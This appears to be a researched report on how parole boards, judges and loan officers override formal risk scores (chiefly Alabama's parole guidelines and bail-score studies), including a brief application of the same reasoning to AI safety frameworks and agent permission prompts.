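# Human Discretion and Formal Rules for AI Permissions and Deployment

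## Scoring rules, human review and what counts as erosion

A formal decision rule is a rule written in advance that turns stated inputs into a decision. For example, a bank may approve every loan applicant whose credit score reaches a set figure, and a parole board may release every prisoner whose points put him in the low-risk group. Institutions adopt such rules to make decisions more accurate and more consistent between officials. Many also give someone discretion, the authority to decide a case without following the rule's result. An override is a decision by that person that differs from the rule's result. It is permissive if it allows what the rule would refuse, and restrictive if it refuses what the rule would allow.

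Officials are given discretion because rules sometimes give the wrong result. But discretion can also make a rule ineffective, when officials still add up the points and file the form but decide much as they would have without either. Parole boards, courts and banks have long faced the question of which is happening and how to tell. AI developers now face the same question about their rules for which models they may release and what an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own) may do.

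The Michigan Court of Appeals (2019) considered the case of a prisoner named Albers, whose score of +6 on the state's parole guidelines put him in the "high probability of parole" category. The board may refuse parole to such a prisoner only for "substantial and compelling" reasons, which it must put in writing. Safe & Just Michigan, a group campaigning to tighten the law, said in its fact sheet *Objective Parole Reform for Low-Risk Offenders* (2018) that the board interpreted that phrase very loosely and often appeared to refuse low-risk prisoners anyway. If the group was right, two prisoners with a score of +6 could receive different decisions, and nobody could tell from the guidelines which of them would be paroled.

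### How a scoring rule works

The designer of a scoring rule picks a handful of facts that go with good or bad outcomes and assigns points to each. The user adds up the points and compares the sum with a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes. In an early example, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about Illinois parolees, including the type of crime, the length of the sentence and the father's nationality, and simply counted how many were associated with success and how many with failure. The salient factor score, which the U.S. Parole Commission (2002) describes as an actuarial device for judging the risk of a parole violation, has six items, all about criminal history.

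In an invented scorecard for releasing prisoners, a prisoner gets 2 points for a non-violent offence, 3 for having no earlier convictions (1 if there are one or two), and 2 for going the last year without breaking prison rules. The board releases anyone with 5 points or more. A burglar with one earlier conviction and a clean year scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 and is released. If he had broken a prison rule in the last year, he would score 3 and stay in prison. Having a job waiting, or a brother who will take him in, doesn't change his score.

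The points estimate a risk, but data alone can't determine where the cut-off should be. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, argue that whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending counts as high risk is a normative choice. A lower cut-off releases fewer people who will do harm but detains more who would have done none. An official may therefore disagree with a scoring rule because she thinks it has misjudged a particular prisoner, or because she thinks the cut-off is wrong for everyone. If she overrides the rule case by case for the second reason, she is in effect setting a private cut-off.

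### Binding rules, presumptions and advice

How much an override means depends on how binding the rule was. An official has no authority to depart from a fully binding rule, and may faithfully apply a bad one. Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, came close to having such a rule in misdemeanour cases before a court-approved settlement in 2019. A rigid schedule tied release to the defendant's ability to pay and, according to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), kept large numbers of poor defendants in jail.

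A presumption settles the case unless the official can give a reason of a stated kind. For example, under the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 791.233e*, the parole board may depart from the guidelines in either direction, but only for "substantial and compelling objective reasons stated in writing". The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 339* (2018) added the word "objective", but the courts had already set a high bar. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2020) quoted older cases that described such a reason as objective and verifiable, and as existing only in exceptional cases. However, the Michigan Supreme Court (2023) treated the decision to depart as discretionary because the statute uses the word "may". A presumption constrains officials only to the extent that someone is willing to reject poor reasons.

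An advisory rule does not bind the decision-maker. In the 2008 edition of its rules, the U.S. Parole Commission called its time ranges "merely guidelines" and allowed a clinical evaluation of risk to override the salient factor score where circumstances warranted it. Other rules are partly binding and partly advisory. Under its guidelines for District of Columbia prisoners, the Commission "shall apply" a set of numerical values but may decide outside them "where warranted".

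The distinction matters for reading the evidence, because departing from advice breaks no rule. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges who receive risk scores override them at high rates, and that the scores have at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Where judges were free to ignore the scores from the start, these findings are weak evidence that discretion defeats rules. Cases where an official was supposed to follow a rule and over time stopped are stronger evidence.

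### The formula and the clinician

Whether people should have this freedom depends partly on whether they predict better than formulas do. Psychologists have argued about that since Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Prediction is "clinical" here if a person combines the information in their head and "statistical" if a formula combines it, wherever the information came from. Meehl practised psychotherapy himself and held that a therapist has unique powers because he is an organism like his client, but he doubted that those powers would show in plain prediction.

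Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the book's central passages. Meehl had between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly they were selected, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. One of the studies compared Burgess's count of 21 facts with the judgment of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly more accurate when they predicted success on parole (85% and 80% right, against 76% for the count) but much less accurate when they predicted failure (30% and 51%, against 69%), even though they, unlike the count, could set hard cases aside as doubtful.

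Meehl himself listed weaknesses in the studies. Nobody knew how skilled many of the clinicians were. Some formulas had their weights fitted to the same people whose outcomes they then "predicted", which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. Others had weights that someone had guessed, which makes a formula less accurate than it could be. Only five of the studies scored clinicians individually, so the averages in the others could have hidden a few very good ones.

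Later work has mostly supported Meehl, though by a smaller margin than his admirers sometimes suggest. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. A formula did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), covering 67 studies of mental health practitioners, likewise reports only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. But clinicians seldom did better than formulas, and in Meehl's later count of 136 studies they were more accurate in no more than 5%.

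Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued for formulas in a 1989 article, and their *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993) begins with an example from the Pennsylvania parole board. In 743 cases from 1977 and 1978, the board followed its interviewer's recommendation every time but one. About a quarter of the released prisoners failed within a year. The interviewers had rated each prisoner's prospects and dangerousness, but none of their ratings predicted who would fail. The largest correlation was .06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula with three facts in it (type of offence, number of convictions, recent breaches of prison rules) reached .22, which Dawes and colleagues call very modest. The interviewers predicted less well than the formula even though they had access to the same kind of background facts.

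Experts seem to notice the relevant evidence but weigh it badly. In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes and colleagues describe, pathologists rated nine features of each patient's biopsy slides and then gave an overall verdict on severity. The verdicts were almost unrelated to how long patients lived. A formula that combined the same nine ratings did predict survival, though only modestly.

Most of these studies don't test overrides, because the formula and the clinician worked separately. In a smaller group of experiments, people saw the formula's answer and could try to improve on it. In one that Meehl reports, fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 college freshmen. Counsellors who knew the formula's forecast tended to be less accurate than the forecast itself, though the result was of borderline statistical significance. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave experts a simple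 rule for telling neurosis from psychosis on a personality test, and their judgements were less valid than the rule. In a similar experiment about baseball, participants learned, correctly, that the league's most valuable player had come from the higher-placed team 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball then picked the award winners less accurately than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often.

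Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had tried this in only a few settings. Students' grades and baseball awards are also quite different from parole decisions. Still, these experiments come closest to the situation of an official who sees a score and can override it.

### The broken leg

The best argument for letting people override a formula also comes from Meehl. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would abandon the formula's prediction, because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it and this one will keep him at home.

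A reviewer who knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks should therefore override it, but such facts are hard to recognise. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the formula predicts from recorded facts *X*, while a judge predicts from *X*, from unrecorded facts *U* that bear on the case, and from noise *ε*, such as fatigue or an irrelevant impression. Discretion improves on the formula to the extent that *U* outweighs *ε*. But the two are hard to separate even in their own examples. They list expressions of remorse under *U* and the defendant's demeanour under *ε*, though a judge presumably infers remorse largely from demeanour.

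Medicine has some real broken-leg cases. Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which a critical-care physician who had examined the patients predicted better than the APACHE-II scoring system, which had only its fixed inputs. However, a later version of the score did better than such physicians. A better formula may also be able to use what the doctor sees at the bedside.

Some facts seem decisive enough to override a score only when a reviewer considers one file at a time. When Dawes introduced a minimum score for graduate applicants in psychology at Oregon, he told his colleagues that they would see only those who had passed. He then secretly included applicants who had fallen below the minimum but had some special strength that grades and tests did not reflect. The committee did not notice, and rated none of them highly enough to have a real chance of admission. For each one, there was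 an applicant above the minimum with a comparable strength and better marks.

The bail study by Manchanda and colleagues suggests that facts missing from the record may be common. The researchers took about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 Harris County magistrates and, for each magistrate, built every simple model that fit the decisions well. Between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's decisions fit none of these models. When they read the files for a sample of these cases, they traced every one to an error in the data, an out-of-county charge missing from the dataset, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but no field recorded. Often, the magistrate's advantage was just having a correct record. However, the study compared each magistrate's decisions with that magistrate's usual pattern and did not examine whether the unusual decisions turned out well.

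### A test for overrides

Both sides can be right about their examples, so the practical question is how often overriding a formula corrects a mistake and how often it introduces one. In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl suspected that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions, and so introduce more mistakes than they correct. The derivation below shows when that happens. It and the figures that follow are an illustration, not a finding by any of these authors.

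Take a decision with two possible answers, so that reversing a wrong one makes it right. Let the rule err in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer reverses a share *h* of its wrong answers, which helps, and a share *f* of its right ones, which does harm. The errors left at the end are the rule's mistakes that the reviewer missed plus the mistakes that the reviewer added:

new error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

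This is lower than *e* only if *e·h* is greater than (1 − *e*)*·f*.

Now suppose the rule is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of its mistakes and reverses only a tenth of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 50 of the rule's 100 mistakes but also reverses 90 of its 900 correct answers. That leaves 50 + 90 = 140 mistakes, so the review raises the error rate from 10% to 14%.

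To break even, this reviewer would have to be nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, since there are nine right answers for every wrong one. If the rule erred in only 1% of cases, the reviewer would have to be 99 times as likely. Reviewers can be much less selective when the rule is poor. When Burgess's count predicted success, it was wrong 24% of the time, so a reviewer who caught half of those errors could reverse nearly 16% of the correct predictions and still break even.

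Institutions usually watch how often reviewers override the score, which doesn't show whether the overrides improve decisions. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* (2015) cites a recommended standard under which 5% to 15% of final assessments differ from the score, half of them upwards and half downwards. The reviewer in the example overrode the score in 140 of 1,000 cases, or 14%, which is within the standard, and the decisions got worse. The Canadian paper also reports that overridden assessments tend to predict less well than the scores they replace. But it finds that professional judgement guided by a set structure is about as accurate as the actuarial measures, so *h* and *f* depend on how an institution organises the review.

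So far every mistake has counted the same. Suppose instead that a wrongful approval does ten times the harm of a needless refusal, and that the reviewer's skill is unchanged.

| 1,000 cases, 100 of them wrongly decided by the rule | Harm under the rule alone | Harm after overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The rule approves; the reviewer may refuse | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 50 × 10 + 90 × 1 = 590 |
| The rule refuses; the reviewer may approve | 100 × 1 = 100 | 50 × 1 + 90 × 10 = 950 |

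With the same ability to spot errors, a reviewer cuts the harm by two-fifths when making restrictive overrides but multiplies it more than ninefold when making permissive ones. In general, restrictive overrides help when *e·h* times the loss from a bad approval exceeds (1 − *e*)*·f* times the loss from a needless refusal. For permissive overrides, the two losses are swapped. With the figures above, restrictive overrides help once the loss from a bad approval exceeds 1.8 times the loss from a needless refusal.

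In the first row of the table, where one kind of error is ten times as harmful as the other, refusing all 1,000 cases would do 900 units of harm, less than the rule's 1,000. A rule that does worse than refusing every case has its cut-off in the wrong place, and the remedy is to move the cut-off for everyone. Reviewers who appear to improve on such a rule may have no special insight into individual cases.

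The test is hard to apply to real institutions because *h* and *f* depend on knowing which answers were wrong. A parole board finds out how the prisoners it released behaved, but not how those it kept inside would have behaved, so the harm from a restrictive override is largely hidden.

### Erosion and correction

From here on, erosion means a lasting loss of a rule's influence on decisions while the rule officially remains in force. A rule influences a decision if the decision would have been different had the rule produced a different result. A single override, even a foolish one, is not erosion, and neither is open repeal.

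The usual measure of whether officials follow a rule is the conformance rate, the share of decisions that match the rule's answer, but it can mislead. Suppose a parole board's rule favours releasing 20 prisoners out of 100, and the board refuses the other 80 and half of the 20. Its conformance rate is 90% over all cases but 50% over the cases the rule would approve. Only the second figure shows that prisoners the rule favours have no more than an even chance of release, so it is the better one for assessing a board like Alabama's, which has refused many prisoners whom its own guidelines favoured. A high rate also proves little by itself, since officials may agree with a rule that they never consult.

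In correction, unlike erosion, the reviewer acts on a fact that the rule did not take into account and records it so that others can check it. Over many cases, she fixes more errors than she introduces, with each kind of error weighted by the harm it does. If the same reason keeps coming up, somebody changes the rule. The District of Columbia shows how erosion can turn into correction. In a random sample of 100 cases that its parole board decided in 1997, the U.S. Parole Commission found departures from the guidelines in more than half, so by then the guidelines decided rather little. The Commission looked at the reasons for the departures, which mostly concerned signs of a risk of violence in the prisoner's offence or record, and wrote those factors into a new point score. That restored a rule which officials could be expected to follow. The change does not prove that the board was right,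 because a factor that officials often cite may still predict poorly.

Human discretion can correct or erode two kinds of AI rule. The first governs approval to release a model. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. The second governs permission for an agent to act, often through a permission prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse a particular step such as deleting a file. Setting aside an alarming test result is correction if a developer's staff do it because they have found a fault in the test, and they record the fault and repair the test. It becomes erosion if they set such results aside whenever a launch date is near and leave the published framework unchanged. A user similarly erodes a permission rule by allowing every request unread, since the prompt still appears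 but no longer stops anything.

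## How parole boards and judges depart from risk scores

Alabama publishes month-by-month figures on what its parole guidelines recommend and what its three-member parole board decides, so outsiders can count how often the board overrides the guidelines. The figures come from the Bureau of Pardons and Paroles, the state agency that works alongside the board.

### Alabama's score sheet

Under the Alabama Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines* (2020), a total score of 7 or less suggests parole and 8 or more suggests refusal. The maximum is 2 points for the severity of the offence, 5 for a standard risk assessment, 5 for breaches of prison rules in the last year, 3 for neglect of required programmes, 2 for lack of a plan for life outside, and 2 for opposition from victims or others with a stake in the case.

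A man who hurt someone during a robbery might get 2 points for a high-severity offence, 2 for moderate risk, 1 for an unfinished release plan and 2 because his victim objects. If he has kept the prison rules and completed his programmes, he scores 7 and the guidelines suggest parole. One non-violent breach of the rules in the last year would raise his score to 8. The offence and the victim's objection add at most 4 points together, so they can't lead to a suggested refusal on their own.

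The board has granted parole much less often than this sheet recommends. According to the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles' *Monthly Statistical Report* (September 2025), the board granted parole in 53% of cases in fiscal year 2018 (3,730 of 6,993) and in 8% in fiscal year 2023 (312 of 3,791). Some of that fall came before the 2020 sheet, since the rate had already dropped to 31% in 2019. The rate kept falling while the sheet was in force, from 20% in 2020 to 8% in 2023, then rose to 20% in 2024 and 23% in 2025.

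In May 2025, the board heard 187 cases and granted parole in 33. The guidelines had recommended parole in 79% of the 187 cases, or about 148. The board therefore made at least 115 restrictive overrides, denying parole to people whose scores favoured release. It made at most 33 permissive overrides and may have made none.

The year's totals also suggest that the board gave far more weight to the offence than to the risk score. It paroled 26% of low-risk applicants and 25% of moderate-risk ones, though the sheet puts them 2 points apart. It paroled 34% of people convicted of non-violent offences but only 11% of those convicted of violent ones. However, the two groupings overlap, and the Bureau does not report parole rates by risk level within each type of offence. If many low-risk applicants were older prisoners serving time for murder, for example, that alone could lower the low-risk rate.

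In July 2025 the governor replaced the board's chair, Leigh Gwathney, whose term had ended. The grant rate rose by more than half, from 18% in June to 29% in July, and stayed at about 30% through September. The scoring sheet did not change over this period, and the share of cases in which the guidelines recommended parole hardly moved. The new chair can't have caused all of the increase, because the board granted 32.4% of requests at two hearings he did not attend, according to the Alabama Political Reporter (2025), a news site. Gwathney's departure may explain it, or pressure from the legislature, which had threatened the board's funding.

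### What Alabama's conformance rate counts

The Bureau reported a conformance rate of 22% for May 2025. A footnote defines this as the percentage of cases in which the board's decision matched the guidelines' recommendation, so refusing parole to someone the guidelines also disfavoured would count as a match. But the published numbers fit a calculation that leaves out matching refusals. In September 2025, the guidelines recommended parole for 144 people and the board paroled 53. Dividing 53 by 144 gives 37%, the rate the Bureau reported. Including matching refusals could have raised it to 50%.

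Dividing grants by recommended grants is a sensible way to measure a board that mostly refuses parole, for the reason given earlier. But the result equals the share of favoured applicants who were paroled only if every grant went to one of them. If the board paroled anyone against the guidelines in May, that share was below 22%.

Five years earlier, the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles seems to have used the other method, counting the share of all decisions that agreed with the guidelines. The rates in its *Parole Guideline Conformance Rate by Month* (2020) fit that method and are too high to be grants divided by recommended grants. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two, assuming that every grant went to an applicant the guidelines favoured.

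| Month | Granted | Recommended for parole | Reported conformance | Grants ÷ recommended grants | Agreement over all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 9% | 78% | 31% | 12% | 31% |
| July 2020 | 21% | 69% | 52% | 30% | 52% |
| May 2025 | 18% | 79% | 22% | 22% | 39% |
| September 2025 | 29% | 79% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

By either measure, the board followed its guidelines about as closely in 2025 as in the middle of 2020. The reported rates, 52% for July 2020 and 22% for May 2025, can't be compared directly because they use different measures. Grants fell very low between those dates, but the figures suggest that the guidelines never had much influence on the board's decisions, at least since the Bureau began reporting on them.

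### The guidelines of September 2025

Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama lawmakers question parole board chair on low releases* (2024) describes a hearing at which Senator Clyde Chambliss complained that the board was denying parole to almost three-quarters of the people who met the criteria. He said that either the board or the guidelines "needs to be adjusted to reality". The legislature then made part of the board's funding depend on new guidelines, and the state revised the existing ones.

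The draft appeared in May 2025. According to the Alabama Political Reporter's *Bureau of Pardons and Paroles board proposes scoring guideline changes* (2025), it doubled the maximum score for offence severity to 4 points, with a new "very high" level for sex offences and for felonies in which someone was hurt. It also lowered the cut-off for suggesting parole to 5 points, while 6 to 8 would be neutral and 9 or more would suggest refusal. If nothing else on his sheet changed, the robber in the example above would go from 7 points and a suggested parole to 9 points and a suggested refusal. Even with the lowest risk rating and a finished release plan, he would score 6, which is neutral.

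Representative Chris England thought the draft copied the board's existing habits. "We shouldn't be creating guidelines to increase our conformance rate," he told the Alabama Political Reporter. The board presented the version it adopted in July as a modest revision. *Alabama Parole Board Releases Revised Guidelines* (2025) describes a "small increase" in the weight of severity, more emphasis on repeated violence in prison, credit for education, and a neutral category for evenly balanced cases, in which the board would look to the file and the hearing.

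The new form took effect on September 14, 2025. In September the guidelines recommended parole in 79% of cases. In October they recommended it in 6%, according to the Bureau's *Monthly Statistical Report* for that month. People convicted of violent offences made up more of October's applicants (66%, against 52% in September), but that can explain only a little of the drop. The board itself granted parole in 17% of cases, down from 29%. The published rate of agreement, which the Bureau now calls "concurrence", rose from 37% to 90%. Part of that rise comes from the new way of counting, since September's figure would have been at most 50% if it had covered all decisions. Most of the rest comes from the new recommendations.

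In the first nine months of the new fiscal year, the board granted parole in 455 of 2,214 cases, or 21%, while the guidelines suggested it in 13%, according to the Bureau's *Monthly Statistical Report* (2026) for June. Both rates had been climbing, and in May they reached 31% and 20%. Over the nine months, the board's decisions matched the guidelines in 87% of cases.

That figure is little help in judging whether the score affects the board's decisions. If neutral cases count as refusals, a board that turned down every applicant would also have matched the guidelines 87% of the time. The Bureau's reports don't make clear how it counts neutral cases, and this matters because at least 150 of the 455 grants went to people with a neutral or an unfavourable score. If most of those scores were neutral, the board was using the freedom that the new guidelines give it. If most were unfavourable, Alabama's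 board, which used to refuse parole to people its guidelines would have released, is now granting it against the guidelines.

Alabama's change to its sheet can be read more charitably, since the board had plainly been giving the offence more weight than the old sheet did. In the District of Columbia, the U.S. Parole Commission also wrote officials' reasons for departing from a score into a new one. Whether the change improved Alabama's sheet depends partly on whether the offence predicts reoffending. Appleseed (2025), an advocacy group, told the board that people convicted of more serious offences are not more likely to reoffend on parole. It also objected that the draft could count the same victim twice, once under severity and again under the victim's opinion.

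### West Virginia and New York

West Virginia's sheet is much like Alabama's. On the West Virginia Parole Board's *Regular Case Parole Guidelines* (2024), staff add points for the severity of the offence (1 to 3), assessed risk (0 to 5), required programmes (0 to 5) and recent breaches of prison rules (0, 3 or 4). Totals of 1 to 8 fall in Group 1 and totals of 9 to 16 in Group 2. Oddly, a prisoner on the waiting list for a required course gets 4 points, as many as for the most serious class of rule-breaking, although he has little control over how fast the list moves. On Alabama's 2020 sheet, a prisoner in the same position got no points.

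In practice, West Virginia's parole board departs from risk scores to keep people in prison, although a member might have good reason to override some scores in the prisoner's favour. Leah Wang of the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, obtained the board's records for *Parole in Perspective* (2025) and found that it had paroled far fewer people than its guidelines recommended in every month she charted. She found the same for Alabama. Wang still doesn't want the scores to be binding, because she welcomes discretion when it helps an applicant with a bad score and objects only when it keeps someone with a good score in prison. *Factors in Decision*, in the West Virginia Code of State Rules, also suggests that the score isn't binding, since it directs the panel to consider positive and negative factors and not to confine itself to particular areas.

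Under New York's regulation on *Parole release decision-making*, as it stood at the end of 2024, the parole board "shall be guided by" risk and needs principles, including the prisoner's scores on a validated assessment. If the board refuses release and departs from those scores, it must name the scale from which it departed and give a reason specific to that person. The regulation does not require such an explanation when the board releases someone with bad scores.

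*Robinson v Stanford* (2019), a decision of a trial court in Dutchess County, shows the limits of this protection. Dexter Robinson had the lowest possible risk ratings for violence, rearrest and absconding. The board still refused him parole, saying that it had considered the factors in the statute and that his release "would not be compatible with the welfare of society". The judge first upheld the refusal, but Robinson pointed out that she had overlooked the regulation. She then reversed herself because the board had neither named a scale from which it departed nor given an individual reason. She held that Robinson had no constitutional right to parole and ordered only a new interview within sixty days, after which the board could refuse him again if it wrote a better explanation.

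A bill introduced in the New York State Assembly in 2025 would go further by letting courts review the board's reasons for overriding the assessment and forbidding overrides that rest solely on the original offence. The original offence also seems to be the reason for many parole refusals in Alabama.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Courts offer better evidence on how the use of a score changes over time, because researchers can compare the same court system before and after it adopted a risk score. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. It made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, though judges could override it. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), used data on more than a million criminal cases to study the law's effects. Judges substantially changed how they set bail, but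 the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Judges then drifted back towards their old habits. Of the cases here, this comes closest to erosion as defined earlier, because the law clearly changed decisions at first and stayed in force.

Alex Albright studied the same law in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) and found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties were also more likely to adopt the default than judges elsewhere, which widened the statewide racial gap. Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention after accounting for differing regional trends. They may both be right, because Albright looked at the bail that judges first set, whereas Stevenson looked at who stayed in jail. Adjusting for region would also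 remove some of the difference between counties that Albright counts.

Alabama's unadjusted figures show a similar gap. In fiscal year 2025 the board paroled 26% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. The guidelines account for part of this gap. In September, the only month for which the Bureau gives the breakdown, they recommended parole for 83% of white applicants and 75% of Black applicants. But the year's conformance rate was also lower for Black applicants, at 26% compared with 32% for white applicants, so the board seems to have added to the gap produced by the scores. Differences in the two groups' offences may explain some or all of what the board added.

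When judges in Virginia sentenced people for felonies, they received a score predicting the risk of future offending. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores at first led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. Over time, the judges appeared to use the scores less. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, even though the scores had changed who went to prison and for how long.

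Stevenson and Doleac trace some of this to age. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants get high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less blameworthy, and they continued to do so. The researchers simulated every judge following the recommendations fully. The largest change would have been a rise in imprisonment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones, and racial disparities might have increased slightly.

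In Kentucky, overrides of the score treated Black defendants worse, but in Virginia, following the score more closely might have done so. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect of the scores on racial disparities across Virginia, but in the courts that appeared to use them most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. Whether discretion makes a system less equal therefore depends on how equal the outcomes would have been if judges had followed the score.

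### Whether the departures were mistakes

Alabama's board can answer its critics by citing state law. The Code of Alabama's *Standards for Release of Prisoners on Parole* (2023) calls the guidelines "an aid" and public safety the board's paramount duty, and it leaves the decision to the board's "complete discretion". Gwathney told lawmakers that the board tried to look at every individual, that none of its members had written the guidelines, and that she would never decide by quota. Representative Matt Simpson sided with her and blamed the guidelines, which could recommend releasing a murderer after 11 years.

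Boards also argue that they must weigh things a risk score leaves out, such as the gravity of the crime and what the victim's family says at the hearing. That is a fair point about a pure risk score like New York's. It is weaker in Alabama, where the scoring sheet already includes points for both, as the statute requires. A member there who refuses a low-scoring applicant because the victim objects has decided that the objection should count for more than the 2 points on the sheet. Perhaps it should, but then it should count for more in every applicant's case, which is a reason to change the sheet, as the state eventually did.

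The claim that each case gets individual attention is hard to check from outside. Wang found that 15 of 35 states with discretionary parole publish individual decisions online, and that only four of these publish any reasons. Alabama is not one of the four, although its statute requires the board to state its reasons and supply them on request. Alabama Public Radio reports that in 2023 the board refused parole to a man who had died ten days before his hearing, which counts against the claim.

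A parole board never learns how the people it refuses would have behaved, so these monthly figures cannot show how many refusals were wrong. A low reoffending rate among the people it releases is equally consistent with excellent judgement and with refusing almost everyone.

In *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions*, Laqueur and Copus trained an algorithm on people released on parole in New York between 2012 and 2015 to predict who would be arrested within three years, both for any offence and for a violent felony. They then ranked prisoners by predicted risk and estimated what would have happened if the board had released the lowest-risk prisoners first. By what they call a conservative estimate, the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising either arrest rate, while also eliminating racial disparities in release. They checked whether the predictions held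 for people the board had rejected by using prisoners who were refused parole and later released when their sentences ended.

That check is useful but incomplete. Those prisoners were older when they left than when the board refused them, and older people commit fewer crimes. The estimate also depends on what "without raising the arrest rate" means. If the rate is per person released, doubling releases at the same rate would still roughly double arrests among those released. Somebody would have to weigh the additional arrests against the years in prison that the extra releases saved.

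A larger problem is that the study evaluates the board only on preventing crime, although the law gives it other aims too. New York's regulation also requires the board to consider the seriousness of the offence and any statement from the victim. Refusing parole on those grounds may be harsh without being a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac make the same point about Virginia's judges and young defendants, and suggest that earlier studies overestimated how often judges predict badly by mistaking different aims for errors.

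Alabama may soon offer a more direct test. Between July and September 2025, the board paroled 200 people. Its parole rate was much higher than in the spring, while the guidelines' recommendations barely changed. The board would probably have refused some of those people a few months earlier. If the 200 reoffend no more often than the people paroled that spring, the earlier refusals will be harder to defend on public safety grounds.

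## When human overrides improve or worsen decisions

Bail courts and banks have the same difficulty as parole boards in finding out whether overrides improve decisions. A court never learns whether a defendant it kept in jail would have missed a court date, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

Permissive overrides are easier to judge. Suppose a bank's rule refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%, but its loan officers approve some applicants with a predicted risk of 15%. If 8% of those loans go bad, the officers have found good borrowers whom the score missed. If 15% do, they have only raised the cut-off. If 20% do, the bank would have done better by choosing at random from the same applicants. This comparison assumes that the officers entered the applicants' details honestly and that the score is accurate for people the bank normally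 refuses, though the bank has few past loans to check the score against.

### Comparing judges with the score at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the missing outcomes in bail decisions. It covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report scoring each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 on new-arrest risk, about 16% of the total. Judges released 54% of those defendants anyway, and detained 12% of those the tool recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode the tool in 18% of cases.

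Bail decisions are well suited to studying whether human overrides improve decisions because judges in that city, unlike parole boards, have only one lawful aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) low. A judge who detains low-risk defendants and releases riskier ones fails at that aim.

The judges differed a lot in strictness, releasing anywhere from just over 70% of defendants to more than 95%. So that strictness would not pass for skill, the researchers compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been had she released the 80 with the lowest scores:

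difference = judge's misconduct rate − score's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A judge who accepts the score's ranking but applies a stricter cut-off releases exactly the people the score ranks as safest, so her difference is zero. The difference is negative if she ranks defendants better than the score does and positive if she ranks them worse.

However, she will have detained some of those 80 people, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers therefore first estimated how many defendants at or below a given score would have committed misconduct if all of them had been released. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges more or less by chance, so the judges faced similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone in the low-scoring group, so the misconduct rate among the people they released must be close to the rate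 for the whole group. To use the other judges' data too, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, fitted a straight line and read off its value at 100% release. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for defendants the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

Next, they repeated the estimate at many cut-offs to plot the misconduct rate that using the score would have produced at any release rate from just under 70% to 100%. They then compared each judge's actual record with this curve.

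The last step accounted for chance. A judge with a few hundred cases may land above or below the curve by luck, so counting the judges on each side would be misleading. The researchers estimated how much of the spread was noise, then worked out what share of judges were truly above or below the curve. The method estimates that share fairly reliably but is generally too imprecise to grade individual judges.

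### What the bail judges added

About 90% of the judges did worse than the score when they departed from it, and 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the same number of people had been released according to the score. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random, though this estimate is much less certain (standard error of 14 points).

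The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, which is higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. If both figures are right, releasing everyone would have freed 17 more people per 100 defendants and raised the number committing misconduct from about 13.2 to 14.7. Only about 9% of those 17 would have committed misconduct, so the judges were detaining people who were, on average, safer than those they released. This result is sensitive to the estimated overall rate. A different estimation method gives 13.5%, which would make the detained people safer still, but if the true rate were two points higher than 14.7%, they would be riskier than the people released.

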